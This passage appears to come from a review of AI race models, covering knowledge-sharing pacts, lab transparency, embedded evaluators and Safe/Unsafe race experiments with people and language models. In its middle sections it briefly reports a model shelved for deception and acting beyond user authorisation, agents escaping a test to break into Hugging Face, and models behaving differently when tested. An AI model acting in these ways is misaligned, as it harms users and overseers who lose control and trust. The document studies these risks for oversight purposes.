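The model also implies that investment in safety can raise the overall risk. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most advanced version at every stage if the chance of disaster from doing so is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back while it is behind. Above 20%, the leader holds back as well. Safety research that reduced this chance from 21% to 16% could raise the overall risk, because it would make the states willing to use systems they had avoided. Further improvements would reduce the risk again. At higher enmity, states deploy dangerous systems sooner, so a given improvement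 in safety is more likely to help.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* assumes that states can always see each other's knowledge, so it doesn't compare public with private information. It does consider what might happen if espionage made secrets impossible to keep. A hostile laggard could draw level with the leader and so become more patient, but a weak laggard could also gain enough knowledge to make a gamble worthwhile. Which effect is larger depends on how far behind the laggard started.

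The states in this model learn at a fixed rate and don't pay for research, so a laggard can't try harder to catch up or save money by dropping out. Also, when there is more than one equilibrium, the result concerns the safest one. States that failed to coordinate on it could face a higher risk at the same gap.

### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

If a laggard is dangerous because it keeps racing, the leader might offer it something in return for stopping. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such an agreement in *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

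Two states build up knowledge about AI, and each new piece brings some immediate benefit. Any discovery might also be transformative AI, which gives the first state to reach it a lasting advantage and does lasting harm to the other. Research costs money and can cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, the pact ends permanently and the race resumes.

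In the main example, the pact works only if the gap is exactly two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has too good a chance of overtaking. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. With other values, the pact can work over a wider range of gaps.

The stakes in the example are high. In each period after the race, the winner's payoff is 1 and the loser's is −4. If the loser's payoff were only −1, the pact would fail at every gap. The laggard would always accept it, but the leader would have too little to fear from a race. High stakes usually make races more dangerous, but here they give the leader a reason to share.

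A very wide gap can also prevent a race when the immediate benefits of AI research are small. The laggard may then drop out without any agreement, as in the patent races, or the leader may keep sharing because it wants to avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would cause. When the benefits are large, even a laggard with almost no chance of reaching transformative AI first will keep doing research unless the leader gives it a reason to stop.

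If the leader offered money instead of knowledge, a laggard that accepted it and did no research would fall further behind with every discovery the leader made. Eventually the laggard would no longer be a threat, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this might refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the agreement.

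Both states in this model know the size of the gap, and the example could turn out differently if they didn't. If the gap were two, a laggard that thought it was one would keep racing, and a leader that thought it was three would refuse to share. Making the true gap common knowledge would let them reach an agreement that both prefer. But if the gap were one and the laggard had thought it was two, common knowledge of the gap would prevent an agreement.

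However, the states don't need to see everything. In one version, Stafford and Trager let the laggard do research in secret. The pact can still survive if transformative AI is likely to be a long way off, or if accidents are frequent or severe enough to make secret research unattractive. In another version, the leader can hide its discoveries but shares one piece of knowledge at fixed intervals. This can also work, but a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to share. The laggard can't tell whether the leader has been unlucky or is cheating, so the agreement collapses.

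The model leaves out the safety-performance trade-off. States choose whether to do research but not how carefully to do it, so the pact reduces risk mainly by having one state instead of two make and test new discoveries.

Stafford and Trager also use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical example, describing it as an exchange in which nuclear powers shared civilian technology with countries that agreed not to build weapons. The historian Dane Swango disputes this account, arguing that the United States was not committed to helping members when it ratified the treaty and that it shared technology with some countries outside it. Stafford and Trager reply that countries without nuclear weapons demanded such help during the negotiations, and that the final text included it. They also acknowledge evidence that civilian assistance makes countries more likely to pursue weapons.

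Emery-Xu and colleagues read the treaty differently, as a case in which the gap was too wide for a race to be worthwhile. In Stafford and Trager's account, the gap was moderate, and the nuclear powers made concessions because several countries were close to building a bomb. An American intelligence estimate in 1958 had judged that a number of them could do so within a decade. Neither paper has a way to measure how wide the gap was.

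## What AI developers have known of one another, 2019 to 2026

An AI company can find out more about its rivals than governments could about theirs during the Cold War. It can test a rival's model the day it is released, though it can't see how the rival made the model, what the rival has built but not released, or how much work went into safety. Developers also publish less about their methods than they did in 2019.

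### From published methods to public scores

In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version as too dangerous to release. It still published a paper on how the model worked, and it released the full version that November. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the make-up of its training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted both, as well as the computing power used, and OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training details as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish.

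Rival developers now learn about each other largely from test results. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model in its Epoch Capabilities Index. These scores are public, so they are close to common knowledge.

A score still doesn't show how much compute a company used. If two models score the same but one company used half as much compute, that company probably has more room to improve. In the terms of the race models, a score also measures performance rather than capability, because the company may have given up some performance for safety before release.

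Tests can also become too easy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If one company's model could manage 20 hours and another's 60, the test couldn't reliably show either company its own capability, who was ahead, or by how much. That moves the race only part of the way towards the no-information case, which Armstrong and colleagues found safest, because companies also have their own tests and know what they have spent.

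### Models that outsiders can't test

Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so the public scores are out of date. Fudenberg and Koh cite METR's May 2026 report on the risks of AI agents inside companies on this gap. They model the monitoring lag as fixed, but in practice each company decides when to release a model or disclose that it exists.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than its public GPT-6 Astra, had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Mathematicians can check such a proof, but a rival can't tell from it how much compute the model used, how many attempts failed, or whether the model is equally strong at anything else.

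Three weeks later, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at complex tasks, and OpenAI was still working on it.

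For safety reasons, OpenAI gave up releasing a model that was better at complex tasks, so its capability exceeded its performance. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, spoke openly of a trade-off. Rivals learned that the model existed and why OpenAI had held it back, but they had no public score from which to estimate the gap.

AI developers may also learn about one another's capabilities through theft. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) presents three facilitators' reflections on 43 role-playing games in which teams acted as governments and AI companies. Theft of models or technical secrets was among the most common events in the games, though they don't show how often it happens in real life. Where it does happen, a company may know a rival's capability without that becoming common knowledge.

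### How long a lead lasts

The lead has passed between companies, which would not happen if capabilities were fixed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, the longest lead on record. The second-longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives Epoch AI's count of 17 changes of lead from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to the middle of 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

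This seems to favour the second assumption about capability, in which chance redraws it before every round, but the same pattern can arise without any luck. If two companies improve at the same speed and each releases a model every 14 weeks, seven weeks after the other's last release, the lead on the index will change hands every seven weeks, although neither company is ever ahead internally. Some of the 17 changes may also be a company's new model replacing its own older one, because Epoch AI counts the time each model spends on top. If release dates explain most of the changes, the leading companies are in a long tie. In the 2013 model, making capabilities public does the most harm when hostile developers are tied.

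The record of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, points to the third assumption, that effort builds capability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months. Both groups improved over this period, so capability wasn't fixed. But the open models stayed behind on average, which would be unlikely if each generation's ranking were random.

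Open models also make laggards' capabilities easy to observe, since a leader can download a rival's model and examine it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models an ideal form of openness in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. In the model, the labs then slow down because none can get ahead. This kind of openness requires the leaders to publish their methods, a much bigger step than publishing their scores. At present, the most capable models are closed and the open ones are months behind.

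Compute is the closest thing to a fixed capability. A company needs sites, electricity and chips to train a larger model, and it can't change its supply of them much in the weeks between two releases. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the enormous need for compute among the reasons few organisations can steer AI development. Over several years, though, compute depends on investment, so whether it can be treated as fixed depends on the length of the race. Rivals can see a data centre being built, but not how its owner divides its computing power between training new models and serving customers.

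Chance still plays a part, because a company that starts a training run doesn't know exactly what it will get. OpenAI planned an October launch for GPT-6.1 Astra, then found in testing that the model fell short on safety rather than capability. In the game-theoretic models with random abilities, both players see the draw, but OpenAI saw this result first, and its rivals heard about it only because OpenAI told the public.

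AI may also start to build capability by itself. Axios reports that on 6 September, two days before the proof was announced, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". If a better model speeds up research on the next one, a small lead could grow, and the frequent changes of leader would stop. They hadn't stopped by mid-2026, but the index covers only released models, so it might not show a growing internal lead for some time.

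### What outsiders see of safety work

Anyone who uses a model learns something about its capability. They learn much less about the work that went into making it safe, because a careless company may go a long time without an accident. Companies publish system cards describing the tests they ran on a model before release, but they write these cards themselves, and the cards describe the model more than the company's day-to-day precautions.

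Outside evaluators have faced similar limits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then, the company's staff may have been using the model for months. Testing the model also doesn't reveal whether the company monitors every use of it or how the company reacts when something goes wrong. And a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it.

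Even after a serious incident, outsiders had trouble getting the facts. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, from October 2026, describes how a planned two-day visit to OpenAI grew to six days over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the investigators had pointed out gaps. The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that their fear of deterring other developers from inviting investigators had influenced how they drafted and edited the report.

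A company's public statements are a poor substitute for such access. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that teams playing companies in a game stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. These players may be more cynical than real executives, who have reputations and customers to lose. But rivals can't easily tell sincere promises from empty ones. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had paused some training and other work on its most capable models, other companies had to rely on its statement.

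### Embedded evaluators

In August 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that slowing AI development would require ways for companies to share information transparently. The following month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise on 12 September. On 29 September, several large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent evaluation but doesn't say how it should work.

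Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the next day, warned that the promises might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. It proposed that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them.

Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had also begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

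The main dispute was over what evaluators could publish. Two of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings without it. Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it would keep the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

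In October, OpenAI also fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which would make it harder for evaluators to learn what staff know.

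On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

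Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

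Rivals may learn more about each other's safety work from these arrangements, but the arrangements will probably do less to make capabilities common knowledge. The first assessments at OpenAI concern alignment and safeguards, and Anthropic gives evaluators deep access partly because it doesn't want to publish everything they see. Reuters' sources said the companies worried about evaluators carrying secrets to competitors, and that one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. METR, which has agreements with both companies, could learn a lot about how they compare without being able to tell either of them.

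Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag before rivals learn of a new internal capability. The evaluators would have to report the capabilities of unreleased models early enough for rivals to respond. Apollo's four-month assignment wasn't designed to do this. OpenAI made one relevant disclosure itself in November, when it published data on its models' perplexity over time (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Mowshowitz called this an excellent sign.

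### Warnings that look like tactics

A developer may also learn something about danger that its rivals don't know. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) studies two labs that each have a private system for detecting risks. Each lab decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. But even a true warning might be an attempt to slow the other lab down.

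Suppose, using invented numbers, that a danger has a 10% chance of being real. Lab A's system gives an alarm 80% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. If lab B trusts A completely, a warning from A raises B's estimate of the danger from 10% to 47%. But if B thinks there is a 30% chance that A would send a warning whatever its system showed, the same warning raises B's estimate to only 21%.

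Suppose the safety project would cost B 10, and would save it 30 if the danger is real. B should begin the project if it thinks the probability of danger is more than one third. It would act on the trusted warning and ignore the suspicious one, even if A was telling the truth.

B could try to check the evidence, but with these numbers, a warning that passed the check could persuade B to act only if the check exposed at least about 70% of false warnings. This fits the paper's finding that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself. The paper also finds that a lab can undermine trust by sharing only the evidence that makes a danger look most severe.

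B may not act even on a warning it trusts completely. If B would also lose its place in the race by stopping for the project, and that place is worth 15, its total loss rises to 25. B would then act only if it thought the danger more than 83% likely, so it would not act on a trusted warning that put the figure at 47%. If both labs carried out the project together, neither would lose its place, and they would act at 47%. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, in which each lab sets its threshold for action too high because it fears falling behind, and a convincing warning produces no joint response.

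This kind of suspicion already exists. Virtual Intelligence, a commentator's podcast, calls warnings about powerful models the AI industry's most effective marketing. Its examples run from GPT-2 in 2019 to a model in April 2026 that could find unknown security flaws. The podcast isn't strong evidence that the companies were insincere, and a real danger can also be good publicity. But a rival that shared the podcast's view would discount the next warning, much as B does in the example.

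An evaluator that both labs trusted could check a warning without giving the rival all the technical details. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported a similar arrangement, in which the public would get the general findings and trusted technical bodies would get the sensitive parts. They also warned that a developer might face legal or reputational consequences for disclosing a danger before it had a solution. Without some protection, the developer might prefer not to disclose the danger.

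An accident would be harder to dismiss as a tactic than a warning, but it might not slow the race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which losing is worth almost nothing. A limited disaster makes the developers think AI is more dangerous, but each still has the same reason to deploy its system first. It can even speed up the race if each developer trusts its own system more than its rival's, because letting the rival win then looks more dangerous than before. According to the paper, a disaster would help only if it were severe enough to change what the developers stand to gain or lose, for example by leading to legal liability for damage or a windfall clause.

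## Experiments of 2025 and 2026: how people and language models act when behind

Theorists expect a player who is behind to give up in some contests and to gamble in others. Outsiders see too little of real AI companies' safety work to tell which happens. In a laboratory, researchers can set the rules, watch every choice and pay people according to the result.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and 340 of them finished the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe move took the company 1 step forward and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average race lasts nine rounds.

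The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Each round also paid a few points:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

An Unsafe move was therefore faster and paid more, but it added to the player's risk of a setback, which meant losing all their earnings from the race. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. Its probability was the share of their moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

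After each round, the players could see each other's moves, earnings, risk and progress. They were equally capable, since the same move took everyone the same distance, and any gap in progress came from their own moves. All of this was common knowledge. No group raced without seeing the rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would behave differently with less information.

Players had a strong incentive to play Unsafe. Two players who always play Safe can each expect 59 points. If one of them plays Unsafe once in a nine-round race, that player wins by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one Unsafe move in nine carries only a 10% risk, and the player's expected earnings rise to about 99 points. The same jump in payoff from breaking a tie makes close races dangerous in the 2013 model. But if both players always play Unsafe, each can expect 61 points when the maximum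 risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%.

### The planned comparisons

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither. People played Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choices in the gambling task did not usefully predict how they played in the race.

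The researchers then added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which played Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference between this group and the group with a maximum risk of 60% is statistically significant, though one caption in the paper reverses it, judging by the paper's summary table. The comparison is also less clean than one between groups recruited together, because the 10% group took part later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

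People also responded to risk much less than theory suggests. In Fernández Domingos and Han's model, players copy strategies that earn more. If they do so reliably, almost everyone plays Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, and almost nobody does at 90%. But the model fits the data best when copying is very unreliable. At that setting, a player who meets someone earning 50 points more copies them only 62% of the time, compared with 50% if both earn the same.

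### The rival's last move and the gap

The finding that falling behind drives unsafe development comes from unplanned, exploratory analyses. The researchers searched 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round onwards, for anything in the state of the race that predicted an Unsafe move.

The rival's previous move was the best predictor of whether a player would play Unsafe next. If a player had a 50% chance of playing Unsafe after both had played Safe, that chance would be about 65% if the rival had played Unsafe instead. In the preregistered regression, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, the association is less than half as strong and just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

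The evidence about race position is weaker. If both players have just played Safe, being one step further behind raises a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 57%. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first move of the race (p = 0.11). Rounds in which both played Safe must also have been in the minority, since people played Unsafe 58% of the time overall. Among players who have just played Unsafe, those who are behind are estimated to be slightly less likely to play Unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that gives race position the same effect in all situations, players who were behind were no more likely to play Unsafe than players who were ahead.

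The experiment offers fairly good evidence that people act recklessly in response to reckless rivals, but much less evidence that being behind makes them reckless. The first result also depends on players seeing each other's safety choices after every round, which AI developers mostly can't do.

### A setback that hurts only the winner

In this game, an accident wipes out only the winner's earnings. The loser keeps the same few points whether the winner's technology works or fails. This resembles an enmity of 1 in the AI race models. Players had no reason to let a more careful rival win, whereas a laggard in the 2013 model does have a reason when enmity is low. The experiment also can't show whether fear of a disaster that hits everyone would make a laggard more careful.

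Another problem with reading Unsafe moves as gambles is that a player who is certain to lose faces no risk of a setback, and earns 1.4 points (about 3 pence) more from an Unsafe move than from a Safe one, whatever the rival does. A laggard who plays Unsafe may be trying to catch up, or may have given up on the prize and chosen the extra pennies, and these look the same in the data.

When the maximum risk is 90%, a player can even do better by staying behind. If the rival always plays Unsafe, a player who does the same will tie and can expect 7 points. A player who plays Safe once and Unsafe from then on will finish half a step behind and lose the prize, but keep about 17 points.

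### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself, and compared them with the people in the original experiment. The table shows how often each model played Unsafe in the first five rounds, across all three levels of risk, and what best predicted its later Unsafe moves.

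| Player | Unsafe moves | Best predictor of an Unsafe move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap in progress |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No clear predictor |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

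GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did, but for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its rival much as people did, but was far more cautious overall. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while people's choices differed little between the two.

The models' play was also much less varied than people's. Pham and colleagues grouped similar races and found eleven common patterns of play, all of which occurred among the human participants. GPT-5-nano followed one of three patterns in 95% of its races, and Claude Opus 5 always followed one of two. A researcher who used copies of one model to represent competing developers would miss most of this variety.

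Pham and colleagues ran races with three to five players to see how the two OpenAI models behave when they are behind. GPT-5-nano seemed to take more risks when behind. It played Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, 30% in the middle and 33% in last place. GPT-5.4-nano's rate barely changed, from 84% in the lead to 87% in last place. When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed, and it played Unsafe 63% of the time in the lead and 50% in last place.

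Unsafe moves are faster, so players who make many of them tend to end up ahead. Pham and colleagues suggest that this alone may explain the reversal, regardless of how the model reacts to being ahead. The same problem affects the human data, in which winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, and could easily hide a real tendency to gamble when behind. To measure that tendency properly, researchers would have to give randomly chosen players a head start.

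The prompt's wording affected play much more than race position did. Changing the executive's described attitude from most cautious to most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It isn't clear how well the seven models in the table understood the race, because Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% of those about expected earnings. The seven models may well be better at this. Five of them are also small, cheap versions of their makers' models. Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory and limited to the models and prompts they used.

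### When the second player sees the first player's bid

Contest experiments let a player who is behind stop spending, though they don't involve safety. In *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista had 176 students at the University of South Carolina compete in pairs under the lottery rule. The first player invested some points, and the second player saw the amount before deciding how much to invest.

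In the first group, both players valued the prize at 500 points. In the other two, each player's value, which stands in for strength, was a random number between 100 and 900. Players in the second group knew both values, while players in the third knew only their own. Of the four experiments, only this one varies whether strength is common knowledge. The table shows average investments in the last 15 of 30 rounds, when the students had had time to learn.

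| Values of the prize | First mover: predicted | First mover: actual | Second mover: predicted | Second mover: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 500 | 125 | 251 | 125 | 208 |
| Different, both known | 138 | 243 | 89 | 208 |
| Different, each knows own | 128 | 240 | 104 | 198 |

Common knowledge made hardly any difference to total investment. In theory it should have lowered the total slightly, from 232 to 228. The actual totals were 439 with private values and 451 with public ones, but the margins of error are much larger than either difference. The experiment can't rule out a small effect, and the effect might be larger in a contest where the first player's plans depended more on strengths.

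Students in all three groups invested far more than the theory predicts, and second movers did not cut back to compensate. If the prize is worth 500 to the second mover and the first mover has invested 250, the second mover's best reply is √(500 × 250) − 250, or about 104. Second movers in the first group invested twice that on average.

This average combines two very different responses. In 24% of cases in the first group, the second mover invested nothing, or so little that their chance of winning was at most 10%. In another 25%, they matched the first mover's investment or slightly exceeded it, which gave them a 50% to 60% chance. Brookins and colleagues found the same two patterns in the other groups. Students who valued the prize least were the most likely to drop out, although some of them stayed in when dropping out would have been better. A large visible investment therefore discourages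 some rivals but leads others to match it.

### Feedback at half-time

Goel, Yan and Zeidel tested discouragement more directly in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025). They had 180 students in Abu Dhabi compete in pairs in an all-pay contest for 20 dirhams, with bids that added up over two stages. Between the stages, each student learned one of four things: the rival's exact bid, whether it had reached 5 dirhams, whether it had reached 10, or who was ahead.

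The kind of feedback made no measurable difference to total spending, as the theory predicts. Under all four rules, the two players together spent 7% to 9% more than the prize was worth.

The theory also predicts how often players will drop out after seeing the exact gap between them. If the leader is ahead by half the value of the prize, each player should make no further bid with probability one half. The laggard should sometimes drop out because catching up is expensive, and the leader can then sometimes stop too. The table compares these predictions with estimates calculated from Goel and colleagues' regressions.

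| First-stage bids | Player | Drops out: predicted | Drops out: estimated | Average second bid: predicted | Average second bid: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Either | 0% | 17–18% | 10 | 8.4–8.8 |
| 10 and 0 | Laggard | 50% | 48% | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| 10 and 0 | Leader | 50% | 15% | 2.5 | 8.1 |

Laggards did drop out more often as the gap grew, but discouragement explains only part of the 48%, because many players dropped out even when nobody was ahead. The gap raised the dropout rate by about 30 percentage points, compared with the 50 predicted by the theory. The remaining laggards bid enough to keep the average bid almost unchanged.

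Leaders departed much further from the theory. They hardly relaxed at all, and spent about three times as much in the second stage as they should have. If AI developers behave in the same way, a wide and visible gap may do less for safety than the models suggest, since much of the benefit in those models comes from a leader that feels secure enough to slow down. (The students were spending money, though, and a leader in an AI race might find it easier to add precautions than they found it to stop bidding.)

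Money already spent also kept players in the contest. Among laggards facing the same gap, those who had bid 5 dirhams in the first stage were about 17 percentage points less likely to drop out than those who had bid nothing. In theory, past spending should make no difference, because neither player can get it back. A developer that has put billions into a race might likewise carry on when a newcomer in the same position would quit.

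These estimates are imprecise, and Goel and colleagues added their predictions about discouragement after registering the study. But they derived those predictions from the same model as the registered ones, so they had less freedom to search for a pattern than Fernández Domingos and Han did.

### Which replies the experiments could detect

The two contest experiments could detect quitting but not gambling. A player could stop spending at any point, but couldn't choose a riskier method with a small chance of a large gain. In both experiments some laggards quit, but laggards cut their effort less than theory predicts.

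In the AI race experiment, players couldn't quit to save money. They had to choose between Safe and Unsafe every round, and the researchers removed anyone who took longer than two minutes. Safe paid less, so a player who had lost interest in the prize had no reason to choose it. The design could therefore reveal a rise in Unsafe play among players who were behind, but not whether they were taking a risk to catch up or had given up on the prize. The language models played by the same rules, so their results have the same limitation.

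The findings therefore don't contradict each other, even though laggards eased off in one kind of experiment and may have taken more risk in the other. Older tournament experiments cited by Fernández Domingos and Han give better evidence of gambling, since people in them often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win. But few of those tournaments had repeated rounds in which risky moves both sped up progress and made an accident more likely.

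To find out what a laggard prefers to do, an experiment would have to offer three choices in each round: stop and keep the money, continue safely, or continue unsafely at a risk that also applies to losers. Letting only some pairs see each other's capabilities would also test whether common knowledge changes the laggard's choice.

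## Models of 2026 in which rivals watch and respond

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, developers choose their level of safety once, so they can't react to what rivals do. Real companies can, and their leaders say their own restraint would depend on what rivals do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why such coordination is hard.

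### When a firm can see its rival stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology at the same fixed speed. Each decides only when to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, there is some chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. That chance depends on the more advanced of the two technologies, so a firm that stops alone is still in danger from its rival's research. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and each firm keeps earning from what it has built.

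Suppose that a year of development raises a firm's own profit by about 8% and lowers its rival's by about 3%. The hazard rate of a disaster starts at 2% a year and doubles every three years. A firm whose rival has stopped gains 8% a year by continuing, but it risks losing everything at the hazard rate. It therefore stops when the hazard rate reaches 8%, after six years.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at six years in every equilibrium. If both are still going at that point and one stops, the other sees it, finds that continuing alone isn't worth the risk, and stops too. Each firm therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping. Neither stops earlier, because its rival would carry on until then and leave it behind. The argument requires common knowledge that both firms are rational.

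In other examples, the stopping point is known only within limits. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the technology always gets at least as far as a monopolist would take it, and never further than the point at which a firm would stop if it assumed that its equally advanced rival would never move again. In one example where firms compete for market share, these limits are about 1.9 and 3.5 years of development. Without that competition, both would be 1.0 years. Competition makes the race longer and more dangerous, but the race still ends if monitoring is perfect.

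### When news travels slowly

Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a monitoring lag of random length. For simplicity, let the hazard be 10% a year from the start and the discount rate 10%, with the same effects on profit as before. Each firm would then like to stop immediately, provided the other does too. Stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current yearly profit, compared with 6.7 times for racing until disaster strikes.

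A firm that stops first takes a risk. Until its rival gets the news, the rival keeps advancing, which reduces the first firm's profit and prolongs the danger. If the news takes a year on average, stopping first is worth 8.9, which is still better than racing. If it takes ten years, stopping first is worth only 6.1. The average lag at which the two are equal is

(hazard − own effect + rival effect) / (discount rate × own effect),

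or 0.05/0.008 = 6.25 years. With any longer lag, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops, and a disaster is then certain to happen eventually. There are still equilibria in which both stop, but nothing guarantees that the firms will find one.

A more dangerous technology makes stopping easier. If the hazard were 20% a year, the longest tolerable lag would be almost 19 years, because endless racing would be worth much less.

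When the lag is short enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example, though perhaps not promptly. Each would prefer to stop second, because the second firm to stop makes a little extra progress before it hears that the other has stopped. A shorter lag reduces this gain but doesn't change what each firm loses from another year of joint racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that with fast monitoring, the expected delay is at most roughly proportional to the average lag.

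### A rival that may never stop

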